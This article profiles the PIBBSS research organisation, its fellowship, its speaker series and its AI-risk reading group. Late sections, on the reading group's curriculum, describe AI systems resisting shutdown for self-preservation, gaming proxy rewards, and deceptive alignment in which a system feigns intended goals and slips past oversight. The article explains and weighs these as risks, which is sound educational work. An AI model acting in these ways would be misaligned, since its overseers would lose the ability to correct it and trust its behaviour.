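# The PIBBSS speaker series, reading groups and public events

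## What PIBBSS is and why it brings other sciences into AI safety

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) is a research organisation that brings scientists and scholars from outside computer science into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its main programme is a three-month fellowship in which people such as neuroscientists and legal theorists each work on a project with an experienced AI safety researcher as mentor. It has also run talks, a reading group, symposia and workshops, many of them open to the public. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) and keeps the older name for the fellowship.

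Much of this work concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. PIBBSS began from the idea that people who study brains, ecosystems or economies already know things relevant to that problem.

### From a summer fellowship to Principles of Intelligence

Nora Ammann, whose background is in political theory, complex systems and philosophy of science, founded PIBBSS in 2021 with a colleague known as TJ, according to the organisation's funding appeal, last updated around January 2025. An early PIBBSS call for fellows, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, invited evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, sociologists and linguists. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for a summer fellowship for academics.

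The first cohort worked for twelve weeks in the summer of 2022. In a review of that summer, PIBBSS counted 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from the brain sciences and three from biology; the rest were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Each fellow received $3,000 a month. They prepared with a six-week reading group on AI risk, met at a retreat outside Oxford and another near Prague, and heard talks by invited researchers roughly every two weeks.

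Ammann left the directorship in spring 2024 to join a programme on AI safety at ARIA, a British government research agency. In *New Executive Team & Board*, Ammann named Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić as joint successors. Teixeira would lead the research, and Nešić would continue to run operations, as he had for about two years. Ammann joined a new board. That summer the third fellowship moved to LISA, a London office where many AI safety researchers work. By then the organisation had also begun to support "affiliates", researchers who stay on for longer projects.

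By January 2026, PIBBSS was using its new name, PrincInt, and taking applications for two programmes. One was a summer fellowship in London, with $4,000 a month and help with housing. The other offered two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, on the mathematics behind interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. PIBBSS also planned its first winter cohort. Its call for applications described a programme for about 20 fellows in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with regular talks and a closing symposium, and listed more than 73 past fellows.

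PrincInt also works with Iliad, which trains mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists for alignment research. The listing *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* described their joint pilot as giving researchers six weeks to develop a proposal in applied mathematics. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, two programmes grew out of the pilot: a month of taught coursework, which Iliad offered three times in 2026, and a three-month mentored fellowship, which it runs with PrincInt. In the spring of 2026 PrincInt was looking for one research manager to serve both the Iliad and PIBBSS fellowships, and for engineers to join its own interpretability team. PrincInt started out recruiting biologists and philosophers but had by then moved some way towards mathematics and machine learning, perhaps partly because of its experience in 2022.

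### The PIBBSS bet

The organisers call their rationale a bet. According to PIBBSS's call for the 2024 fellowship, parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems can help people understand key aspects of the alignment problem. Ammann explained the reasoning at length in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, while she was still director. She started from the problem that the AI systems that most worry safety researchers do not exist yet, so nobody can run experiments on them. Some researchers study present systems instead and assume that future ones will be similar in the ways that matter. Others reason about an idealised, perfectly rational agent and assume that a very powerful AI would come close to it. Ammann wanted to add evidence from things that already behave intelligently and that scientists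 can observe today.

The bet therefore rests first on the claim that natural and social systems show intelligent behaviour, a phrase Ammann uses broadly and declines to define. A market allocates resources, and an embryo grows from a single cell into a body with its parts in the right places. Few would deny that both processes are sophisticated. Ammann also assumes that similar principles govern such behaviour, at least to some extent, whatever the system is made of, and this is easier to dispute. The fellows did not take it for granted. At the retreat near Prague, they practised arguing out scientific disagreements, including whether representations play a qualitatively different role in human and cellular cognition. Ammann treats the extent of the similarity as something to find out. That is reasonable, but it makes the assumption hard to refute, since one can always treat a failed comparison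 as a discovery about where the similarity ends.

The organisers' next claim, that other disciplines understand parts of this behaviour, is better supported. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying densely connected networks, and some of their methods may suit artificial ones. Economists have a theory of what happens when one party delegates a task to another whose interests differ, which is close to a description of the alignment problem. Biologists know a good deal about cancer, in which cells stop serving the organism they belong to. Ammann sees this as a conflict between levels of one system, of a kind that might also arise in AI.

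The rest of the bet depends on some of this understanding carrying over to AI. What carries over may be a single fact, such as the size of mammalian brains, which people use to forecast AI progress. It may also be a concept, a mathematical technique or a way of organising research. Ammann's advice was to "always be suspicious of the analogies and proxies you use", and to rely most on conclusions that several of them support. This advice is sound as long as the analogies are independent, as she specified, because three comparisons that all start from the same picture of the human mind provide little more support than one.

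Finally, the organisers hold that useful knowledge will go unused unless somebody builds contacts between the fields. A biologist needs a long introduction to understand what worries alignment researchers, and few alignment researchers have time to learn biology. Academic careers are another obstacle. Ammann remarked that a student who wants to combine ecology with computer science needs a supervisor willing to allow it, which is far from certain. The organisers also suspected that academic incentives led the 2022 fellows to aim for papers when a quick forum post would have shared their ideas with other researchers sooner.

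The same review cautions that researchers must stay alert to "disanalogies", the ways natural systems and AI designs differ. It adds that the organisers are "skeptical" of work that is "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and want a specific reason why a given field should illuminate a given problem.

### Where knowledge carried over, and where it did not

Ecologists study how different species share an environment, so their models seem well suited to predicting the behavior of many AI systems together. But those models usually include space and resources, and Ammann could not say what would correspond to either when language models exchange text. Ecologists' field studies of real animals also help little, because the question requires a computational ecology that, in her view, hardly exists. She thought the work was worth doing, but she had not yet seen an experiment of this kind that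 changed her mind about anything.

The first fellowship allows a broader comparison. Nine of its 18 projects dealt with the general nature of intelligent systems. Four of those belonged to agent foundations, theoretical research on what agents, goals and optimisation are; three dealt with complex systems made of many interacting parts, and two with digital minds and brain-inspired AI. The organisers found that these areas made progress most consistently, with about half of the projects gaining momentum. Five further projects tried to bring ideas from evolutionary biology, cognitive science or statistical mechanics to the foundations of prosaic alignment, which is alignment research aimed at systems built with present machine-learning methods. Some did well, but results varied more, and mentors came away less excited by them than by the rest. (The remaining four projects, on the ethics of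 machine learning and on applied experiments, play little part in the comparison.)

The organisers explain this by differences in vocabulary. A decision theorist who asks what makes something an agent is already asking a question in agent foundations, so the fellowship only had to steer the choice of question towards alignment. An evolutionary biologist who turns to deep learning has more work to do, because natural selection acts on a population of organisms that reproduce, while training usually adjusts the numbers inside a single network, step by step, to reduce its errors. Before results about one can be applied to the other, somebody has to work out what in the network corresponds to a population, a mutation or fitness. The organisers concluded that such projects required largely new concepts, and noticed that the successful ones tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning.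 They admitted that their own teaching had not made up for the other fellows' lack of that knowledge.

This evidence is thin. It compares five projects with nine, the organisers and mentors judged the projects themselves, and the organisers published no success rate for the prosaic projects to compare with the "half" they reported for the others. Fellows who knew machine learning may also have had other advantages. Still, the organisers were seeking money for a second year and had little reason to invent a weakness in their central idea, and their explanation seems plausible.

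If the finding is right, it counts against the bet more than it first appears to. Knowledge transferred most easily to agent foundations and related areas, where the organisers acknowledge that the benefit for safety is mostly indirect, through better foresight about how AI will behave and material for later technical work. It transferred least easily to the research closest to practical methods. Even the easy cases may be weak evidence. If complex-systems scientists and agent-foundations researchers were already asking much the same questions, the fellowship was useful in connecting them, but this was a weaker test of whether insights can transfer between very different fields.

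The organisers responded by planning more teaching in machine learning and by giving more weight to machine learning experience when choosing fellows for prosaic projects. Two years later, in a review of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported more projects on present-day systems and more results ready for publication. It also hoped for a better balance of research directions in future, since variety is usually the programme's strength.

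There have been successes on the prosaic side since then. The organisers most prominently cite a 2024 paper by Adam Shai, a neuroscientist by training, and colleagues. They used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an observer must keep track of to predict a process, to study transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The activity inside the trained networks formed the geometric pattern that the theory predicts for an ideal observer. The theory was exact enough for researchers to know beforehand what they should find. Matthew Clarke, a 2024 fellow from biomedical research, studied the "features" into which interpretability researchers break down a network's activity. Clarke found that features occur together in uneven patterns, although a common assumption was that they are independent. The organisers credit Clarke's scientific training for the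 rigour of the work. The research drew on no facts about living things, which suggests that the fellowship may bring in good researchers even where their old subject is of little use for understanding AI.

### The place of the public events

By 2024 PIBBSS had sorted its activities into research, talent and field-building. Research is the long-term work of its affiliates, and talent covers the fellowship and Horizon Scanning, a search for promising academics. Field-building, which brings people, ideas and contacts into a research field, includes the speaker series, the reading group and other events. These categories overlap, since fellows go to the talks and speak at the symposium. In its appeal to donors, PIBBSS planned two reading groups a year on a minimal budget of $1.2 million and three on its preferred budget of $3 million, but said it would spend small unrestricted gifts on extra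 fellows first.

The speaker series consists of online talks by researchers from inside and outside alignment, and is meant to find out whether particular lines of outside research could contribute to alignment. The organisers started it for the fellows, but by February 2024 PIBBSS was inviting the public to register and posting recordings when speakers agreed. The reading group, Key Phenomena in AI Risk, is a guided introduction to the dangers of advanced AI for people trained in other subjects. At the symposium, which ran over four days in September 2024, fellows present their projects to an online audience and then answer questions in smaller groups. Workshops bring AI safety researchers together with specialists from a neighbouring field, such as the physics of information, to work on shared questions. Retreats are smaller gatherings for fellows, mentors and a few guests, where newcomers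 learn about AI risk and get criticism of their plans before they have work to show publicly.

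## The speaker series

PIBBSS started its talks as a trial within the 2022 fellowship. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, presented shard theory, the idea that training gives a learner many small drives, each active in certain situations, instead of one overall goal. Simon DeDeo spoke about the theory of explanations, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, spoke about agency at several levels of organization in living things. PIBBSS said it might open the series to others if the trial went well.

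The talks continued in 2023 with two purposes. Ammann and Nešić's *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship describes one set of events that introduced fellows to AI safety research, and other "semi-regular" events, part of PIBBSS's wider field-building, at which researchers from many fields explored how their work bears on AI risk. Nešić announced five of these public talks in a forum post, *PIBBSS Speaker events comings up in February* (2024), and invited readers to join a mailing list because PIBBSS would not usually advertise later talks on the forum.

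| Date (2024) | Speaker | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Konrad Körding | Interpretability of brains and neural networks |
| 16 February | Daniel Polani | Information and its Flow: a Pathway towards Intelligence |
| 19 February (20 February UTC) | Nathaniel Virgo | Mathematical Perspectives on Goals and Beliefs in the Physical World (with a subtitle about building on the good regulator theorem) |
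| 20 February | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Creating the contexts needed to produce the concepts needed to understand minds |
| 23 February | Abram Demski | Meaning & Agency |

The announcement also named five earlier speakers. Besides Levin, they were Josh Bongard, on building hybrid "agents" from biology and engineering; Miguel Aguilera, on neural computation in systems far from equilibrium; Steve Byrnes, on the safety of brain-like AI; and Tan Zhi Xuan, on Bayesian models of agents with limited reasoning power.

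### Levin on bodies that solve problems

Levin's talk in July 2022, *Intelligence Beyond the Brain*, used morphogenesis, the growth of body form, as its example. Levin defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and argues that groups of cells have it. In one of its best-known experiments, his group disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. During metamorphosis, the organs took unusual routes and mostly stopped once they had formed a normal frog face. If each organ had moved a fixed distance, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled too.

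Levin thinks cells coordinate such work electrically. All cells, not only nerve cells, keep a voltage across their membranes, and many exchange current with their neighbours. In his account, these networks of cells store and process information about the shape the tissue should reach. Some of the evidence comes from flatworms, which can regrow a missing head. When his group briefly disrupted electrical communication between the cells of cut worms, some grew heads shaped like those of other flatworm species and others grew a second head in place of a tail, although their genes had not changed. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, two heads grew back, which suggests that the treatment had lastingly changed the target shape rather than just disturbing one round of growth.

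Levin's main aims are outside alignment; ACM's profile *Michael Levin* lists birth defects, regeneration, cancer and synthetic bioengineering. The most useful part of his work for alignment may be how his experiments are designed. To find out whether something pursues a goal, a researcher can block its usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same result. This test doesn't require deciding whether the thing has a mind, and researchers could also run it on an AI agent. The experiments also show many simple parts reaching a result that no single part represents, as a group of AI agents might.

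But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so a sceptic could accept every flatworm result and call it feedback control rather than intelligence. For safety, the label matters less than whether the target stays the same in new circumstances, and bodies may be a poor guide to how AI agents will behave there. Evolution has tested body plans over a great many generations, and the cells of one body share nearly all their genes and usually die together. Neither is true of AI agents. Levin's group could also change the worm's target through the worm's electrical state. Nobody knows whether a language model stores its goals, if it has any, in a form that is as easy to find and change.

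### The good regulator theorem

Virgo discussed a result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that whatever controls a system well has to model it. They concluded that an engineer designing a controller for airport traffic could start by building a model without fear of wasting effort, and that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

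In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state S, and each state has a fixed probability. A regulator responds to the state with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator does well if it makes the outcome predictable. Conant and Ashby measure predictability by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. An optimal regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy. According to the theorem, the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), so the regulator always responds to the same state in the same way.

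Suppose that the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and that a regulator can heat a room, idle or cool it, with these results:

| Weather | Heat | Idle | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too warm | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | too warm | too warm | comfortable |

One possible regulator cools on hot days, idles on mild days, and on cold days either heats or idles with equal probability. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6. (These probabilities follow an example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.) The entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heated on cold days, the room would always be comfortable and the entropy would be zero.

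The proof generalises this step. If a regulator produces different outcomes from the same state at different times, it can shift probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. That makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore randomise only between actions that have the same result, such as idling and cooling on a mild day. Conant and Ashby regard this randomising as unnecessary complexity. Once the regulator always uses the same one of the equivalent actions in a given state, its response to every state is fixed, which completes the proof.

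In Conant and Ashby's proof, calling a regulator a "model" means only that a mapping, h, leads from what the system does to what the regulator does. They admitted that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though they considered these needlessly complex. Later writers usually make the much stronger claim that a good regulator must *contain* a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) does so even while denying that the theorem supports machine consciousness, and *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) speaks of containing "a good approximation" of the system.

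Such a mapping can discard almost everything about the system. If a regulator heats on cold days, idles on mild ones and cools on hot ones, an observer can tell the weather from its actions. A regulator that cools on both mild and hot days is just as good and just as simple, but the observer can no longer tell those days apart. If a fourth action sends everyone to a cellar that is comfortable in any weather, a regulator that always takes that action is optimal and fully deterministic, yet it ignores the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation* raises the same problem of the constant response, and treats the theorem as a neat result about entropy that has little bearing on models.

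The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state, so it never needs to remember, infer or predict anything, which are the tasks where an internal model would be most useful. Partly for such reasons, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the theorem has little immediate use in research on neural networks, since its premises are unlikely to hold in practice. John Wentworth used a richer setup in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) to reach a stronger conclusion, showing that a bottleneck on information can force the best minimal regulator to build a model internally.

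### What Virgo's later work changes

About eighteen months after the talk, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They changed the definition of having a model so that an observer attributes beliefs to the regulator, and these beliefs must change consistently as the regulator acts and receives information.

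A simple thermostat shows how this works. It has two internal states, on and off. At each step the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then receives a reading of "low" at 19 degrees or below, "high" at 22 or above, and "middle" in between. A low reading switches it on, a high reading switches it off, and a middle reading leaves it as it is. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 22 degrees.

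Virgo and colleagues look for a set of combined states, each pairing a state of the regulator with a state of its environment. Every pair in the set must meet the goal, and the system must never leave the set once inside. For the thermostat, one such set pairs "on" with 19, 20 or 21 degrees and "off" with 20, 21 or 22. The observer can read the thermostat's beliefs off this set. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. After a step of heating, it should expect 20, 21 or 22. If the reading is high, only 22 remains possible, and the thermostat switches off. Its new belief, 20 to 22, includes the true temperature but is less precise than the evidence allows. The definition allows a regulator to forget information in this way, but not to rule out a state that its earlier beliefs and the new reading leave open.

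The theorem states that an agent can keep the combined system within the goal, from a suitable starting point, if and only if an observer can attribute to the agent consistent beliefs about its environment under which it always expects to meet its goal. The agent does not need to see the whole environment, and the goal can concern the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature.

Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state and holds the door just by being there. The theorem still attributes to it the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and guide the next step of the search. Most interesting systems lie somewhere in between, and the theorem does not show where. Virgo and colleagues therefore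 reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always begin with a model.

Neither theorem shows that every AI capable of controlling its surroundings has a model of them somewhere inside, as the popular version of the 1970 theorem claims. Such a guarantee would be very useful for alignment, because interpretability researchers could be sure there was a model to find. The newer theorem does give a precise account of what it would mean for an AI's internal states to act as beliefs, which researchers could try to apply to real networks. But the observer chooses the goal, and another observer may attribute different goals and beliefs to the same machine. This is a problem for anyone trying to discover what an AI "really" wants, although the system's behaviour limits which interpretations fit. The mathematics also covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps and never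 leave the acceptable range, whereas real AI systems often behave randomly and sometimes fail.

Virgo and colleagues presented the paper at the Artificial Life conference in October 2025. In the acknowledgements, they thank other researchers and funders but do not mention PIBBSS, so there is no evidence that the talk influenced the work.

### Körding on what neuroscience can show about a network

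Körding, a neuroscientist, spoke on interpretability in brains and artificial networks. PIBBSS's announcement gives only the talk's title, but Körding had examined the question in a well-known 2017 paper with Eric Jonas, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Neuroscientists have no full explanation of a brain to check their methods against, so Jonas and Körding applied those methods to a simulation of the 6502, a chip used in early home computers that engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as the chip's "behaviours".

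In one test, Jonas and Körding disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors perform small, general operations that the game happens to need, but researchers who saw the same result in a brain might announce that they had found the region for *Donkey Kong*. In another test, the activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their job was not to represent brightness. Jonas and Körding concluded that the methods found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

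Interpretability researchers use similar methods. They switch off parts of a network to see which abilities suffer, and they look for units whose activity follows some feature of the input. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every unit and repeat an experiment exactly. The chip study is a warning against relying on that advantage, since Jonas and Körding had complete data too. It also suggests trying a method first on a system whose workings are already known.

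A method that fails on a chip might do better on brains and trained networks. Engineers designed the chip in separate modules, and losing one transistor can stop it from working, while brains and networks develop through learning and often tolerate the loss of single units. One 2023 fellow told Ammann and Nešić that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over "one-to-one" and that some may be of no use in interpretability. The fellow still thought that studying the geometry of activity across many neurons was promising.

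### Who spoke

PIBBSS named twelve speakers across its announcement and its review of the 2022 trial. Four of them, Turner, Byrnes, Benson-Tilsen and Demski, work mainly on alignment. Levin, Körding and Aguilera study living things or brains. Bongard, Polani, Virgo and Xuan come from robotics, artificial intelligence, artificial life and computational cognitive science, all close to computer science. DeDeo, whose work spans physics and the study of human reasoning, is the closest to a social scientist. These groupings are rough. PIBBSS gave its lists as examples, so there were probably other speakers.

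None of the twelve is an economist, lawyer, sociologist or political theorist, although PIBBSS set out to learn from social systems as well as biological ones. The fellowship had a similar imbalance. After 2022, PIBBSS judged that it had done well at attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists but poorly with legal and political theorists. A year later, Ammann and Nešić still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems but reported more success with neuroscience, dynamical systems and evolutionary theory.

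The speaker series is perhaps more telling than the fellowship, because a fellow has to apply and give up three months, while a speaker needs only an invitation and a free hour or two. If social scientists were missing, it is more likely because the organisers knew fewer of them or found their work less relevant. Some speakers were already part of the PIBBSS network. Demski had mentored a 2023 fellow, and PIBBSS describes Xuan, who later joined its board, as involved "from the start". Their talks may have been valuable, but they did less to bring in new fields than a talk by Levin or Körding.

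### Recordings and the record after February 2024

When a reader of the February 2024 announcement asked about recordings, PIBBSS replied that the first few from the series would be on YouTube soon. The best-documented recording is Levin's, which is listed on his website with a date of 13 July 2022 and a length of 1 hour 53 minutes.

There is no easily found record of public talks or their speakers from 2025 or 2026. The series may have continued, since PIBBSS had moved its announcements to a mailing list and still listed the series in its January 2025 appeal to donors. Other evidence suggests that it had a smaller role. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship mentions only semi-regular events for fellows in London. The programme's director, Clem von Stengel, organised these partly by drawing on researchers based there. An unofficial copy of the organisation's home page from February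 2026, *Connecting scientists*, presents the fellowship, the affiliate programme and the residency but no speaker series, though a home page may not list everything. The fellowship still includes talks, as in the plans for Cape Town.

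## The reading group on AI risk

Key Phenomena in AI Risk grew out of the six-week reading course that prepared the 2022 fellows, many of whom knew little or nothing about AI risk. The organisers called the course's format the "Deep Read". In its review of that summer, PIBBSS judged that it had introduced these newcomers to the subject better than expected. It considered running a more developed version of the course for natural and social scientists outside the fellowship.

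### From preparatory course to public group

The first public round followed a year later. In *Announcing Key Phenomena in AI Risk facilitated reading*, Ammann (2023) invited people interested in conceptual alignment research to a free online course, meant particularly for those from philosophy, biology, cognitive science, the social sciences and the study of complex systems. TJ, co-founder of PIBBSS, wrote the curriculum while a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ammann, Sahil Kulshrestha and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who later spoke in the speaker series, contributed ideas.

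Applicants sent a CV and explained why they were applying and what they already knew about AI risk. The organisers looked for people who wanted to contribute to alignment and who would gain the most from the course compared with what they would otherwise have done. The second criterion would favour a philosopher with no contacts in the field over someone who could learn the same things from colleagues.

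The course had an introductory week and six weeks of content. Each group met once a week for a 90-minute call, and members read for at least two hours beforehand. If the introductory week needed no reading, the whole course took at least 22.5 hours.

| Round | Length | Groups planned | People per group, with facilitator | Participants planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 7 weeks | 2 to 6 | 4 to 8 | 6 to 42 |
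| November 2023–January 2024 | 8 weeks | 6 | 4 to 8 | 18 to 42 |

The last column leaves out the facilitators. All these numbers are planned figures, and there are no easily found figures for how many people applied, took part or finished. Two full rounds would have reached 84 people, about four times as many as a summer fellowship. But six groups need six facilitators who know AI risk well, and the organisers appealed for volunteers.

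The organisers treated the first round as a test of whether to continue. According to PIBBSS's *Announcing new round of Key Phenomena in AI Risk reading* (2023), they responded to feedback from participants and facilitators by making the readings more focused, promising more optional technical readings and adding a final week for reflection. They did not publish the feedback, but the changes suggest that some participants had found the readings too diffuse and wanted more technical detail.

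### Reasoning from outcomes, and why it is hard to direct

The curriculum focuses on "misdirected optimization", in which a system effectively pursues the wrong outcomes. The organisers' outline gives each week's claim in a sentence, but the usual arguments for and against these claims are well known. The first three weeks make the basic case that machines can pursue outcomes, that people find it hard to give them the right ones, and that many different goals would lead a machine to seek power. The other three weeks can be read as replies to people who hope to avoid the danger by building systems that only predict, by watching systems closely, or by ensuring that no single system dominates.

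The argument starts from "consequentialist cognition", the curriculum's term for reasoning that selects actions by their expected outcomes. A machine that reasons this way must predict what each action will lead to, score the results and search for the action with the best expected score. Navigation programs already do this. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, while the back road always takes 40. If the probability of a jam is p, the expected time on the motorway is 30 + 30p minutes, so the program chooses the motorway whenever p is below one third. Programmers don't need to write separate rules for rain or football matches, because the program can account for their effect on traffic through p. The same flexibility could let a more capable system find ways to its goal that its designers never considered.

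A map has few roads, but the world offers too many possible actions for any machine to compare them all. Animals rely heavily on habits and local drives, and shard theory, which Turner presented to the 2022 fellows, describes AI systems in similar terms. But the claim doesn't require perfect calculation. People plan weddings by comparing a few rough plans, and their brains are physical systems too. AI agents that plan and correct their own work on long software tasks have since made it harder to doubt that machines can reason in this way, though this doesn't settle whether they do so in pursuit of one stable goal.

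The second week covered why such a system is hard to direct. Designers usually cannot define exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable that tends to accompany it. A hospital judged by its waiting list can improve its figures by delaying when patients join the list, and a machine that searches more widely than a hospital manager may find more such tricks. Training can also teach the wrong lesson even when the reward is correct. If every maze in training has a green exit, a robot may learn to look for green doors instead of exits, and nobody will notice until the colours change.

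A system can understand what its designers want without wanting to do it, just as a con artist can understand his victims' wishes without wanting to fulfil them. *Week 4*, a session plan on MIT's website, makes this point with the orthogonality thesis, according to which high capability does not guarantee good values. The point answers a common objection, that a really intelligent system would understand what its designers meant. Language models do often grasp the intention behind a loosely worded request, which weakens the old picture of a machine that follows instructions too literally. The thesis shows only that capable systems with bad goals are possible, and researchers have to find out by experiment how often training produces them.

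### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals favour similar means. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and both would fail if switched off too early. *Week 4* gives self-preservation and acquiring resources as typical subgoals. A system that can work out that these subgoals help could adopt them without fearing death or desiring power for its own sake.

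Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. An observer who knows nothing about the system's goal might treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. There would then be a three in four chance that the system prefers to stay on. If staying on gave it a choice among 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100. Most goals are better served by staying on because it keeps more options open, even though staying on has no value of its own in this example.

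The argument about AI may remind biologists of animals, nearly all of which seek food and avoid danger although they live very differently. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection favours survival directly, while the argument is supposed to hold even for a system that nobody selected for survival.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that goals are picked at random. Developers train systems towards particular behaviour, which can include accepting correction. A system with a modest goal, such as answering one question, would also gain little from seizing a data centre. Defenders of the argument reply that customers want systems that pursue ambitious goals over long periods, and that such goals bring the incentive back. This seems right, but it makes instrumental convergence depend heavily on the previous week's claim. If developers could reliably make a system willing to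 be switched off, the usefulness of staying on would matter much less.

### Prediction, oversight and many systems at once

A developer who accepts all this might decide to build systems that only make predictions. The fourth week therefore dealt with systems that seek "predictive omniscience", or ever more complete knowledge of what will happen. Better predictions require data and computing power, so a system that can choose how to improve its predictions has a reason to acquire both. It can also improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict. If a video service rewards its software for correctly predicting what people will watch next, the software may score better by steering viewers towards narrower tastes.

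Ordinary forecasting models don't behave this way, because their developers train them on fixed records that their forecasts can't change. The danger arises when a system's predictions influence the data later used to score it, or when the system can collect its own evidence. A careful designer can avoid many such cases, so the argument shows only that prediction is not automatically safe.

In the fifth week, participants discussed why close supervision, another possible safeguard, may favour deceptive tendencies. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the host birds throw out eggs that look wrong. Over many generations, this has favoured cuckoos whose eggs closely resemble the host's. Similarly, if overseers retrain or discard every AI system they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour that remains will be the kind they fail to notice. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and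 Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* describes a more deliberate version called deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to have the goals people want because this helps it achieve its real goals later.

Oversight can still reduce risk when it misses some deceptive systems. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are deceptive and an inspection catches eight of them. Two deceptive systems remain among 92, so the share has fallen from 10% to about 2%. The inspection becomes harmful only if people trust those two much more because they passed. The larger worry is that developers who repeatedly retrain systems against the same test may reward passing it more than behaving well. They can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and using several independent methods. The Global Priorities Institute treats both the likelihood of deceptive alignment and how to identify it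 as open questions.

In the last week of content, participants considered many systems with no common goal. Even what the organisers called an "incoherent aggregation" of such systems could push the world in a bad direction. For example, trees in a forest grow tall to reach the light. If they all stayed short, they would get about as much light without using energy to grow trunks, but a single tree that stayed short would end up in the shade. Companies may similarly hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, although few of them want the resulting economy.

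PIBBSS later listed several dangers of this type in its funding appeal. One is an "ascended economy", in which automated businesses trade mainly with each other and no longer serve human needs. Another is a "robust agent-agnostic process", which leads to the same result regardless of which agents take part.

Competitive pressure towards a result can be real even though no participant intends that result. The test from Levin's experiments is whether rivals soon bring about the same result after one company withdraws, which helps answer a sceptic who says that nothing is being optimised if nobody has the goal. A sceptic could also say that this is ordinary competition, which societies already restrain with laws and taxes, but laws work partly because governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could reduce that need, and *Week 4* includes the gradual disempowerment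 of humans among its catastrophic risks. Nobody knows how quickly this might happen or how well institutions would adapt. A reader who doubts that any AI system will develop dangerous goals of its own can accept this part of the argument, because it needs only systems that do what their separate owners ask.

### Why the course starts from problems

The organisers wanted the curriculum to remain "largely agnostic of solution paradigms". By contrast, the introductory course described in Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* covers both the alignment problem and some of the main research directions that aim to solve it.

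Starting from problems suits PIBBSS's purpose. In the 2022 review, the organisers hoped that people from other fields would help rethink the account of AI risk and find new ways to design AI. People who learn the current methods first may come to see only the problems those methods address. An evolutionary biologist can also use what she knows about mimicry to examine the argument about oversight straight away, but she would need to study machine learning for some time before she could judge a proposal for training a language model.

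This choice leaves the outline with no week on machine learning, existing safety methods or policy. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week introductory group, covers all of these and offers self-paced lessons on neural networks. Ngo's course did not teach practical machine learning either, but its participants did learn what kinds of solution researchers were trying. Someone could finish Key Phenomena with a good understanding of why alignment may be hard but know little about how people are trying to solve it.

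The outline also has no week for arguments against the six claims, which is surprising in a course partly for philosophers, though participants could raise objections in the calls. "Phenomena" is also a strong word for claims that in 2023 were still largely predictions about future systems.

### What the organisers learned about teaching outsiders

The best evidence that such teaching works comes from the 2022 fellows. PIBBSS estimated that 11 to 15 of the 20 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. It believed the programme had made a real difference to 12 of them, often because they had known little about the subject before. Three fellows later wrote an introduction to AI risk for researchers in fields such as physics and biology. The organisers cautiously concluded that AI risk was somewhat more accessible to natural and social scientists than they had thought.

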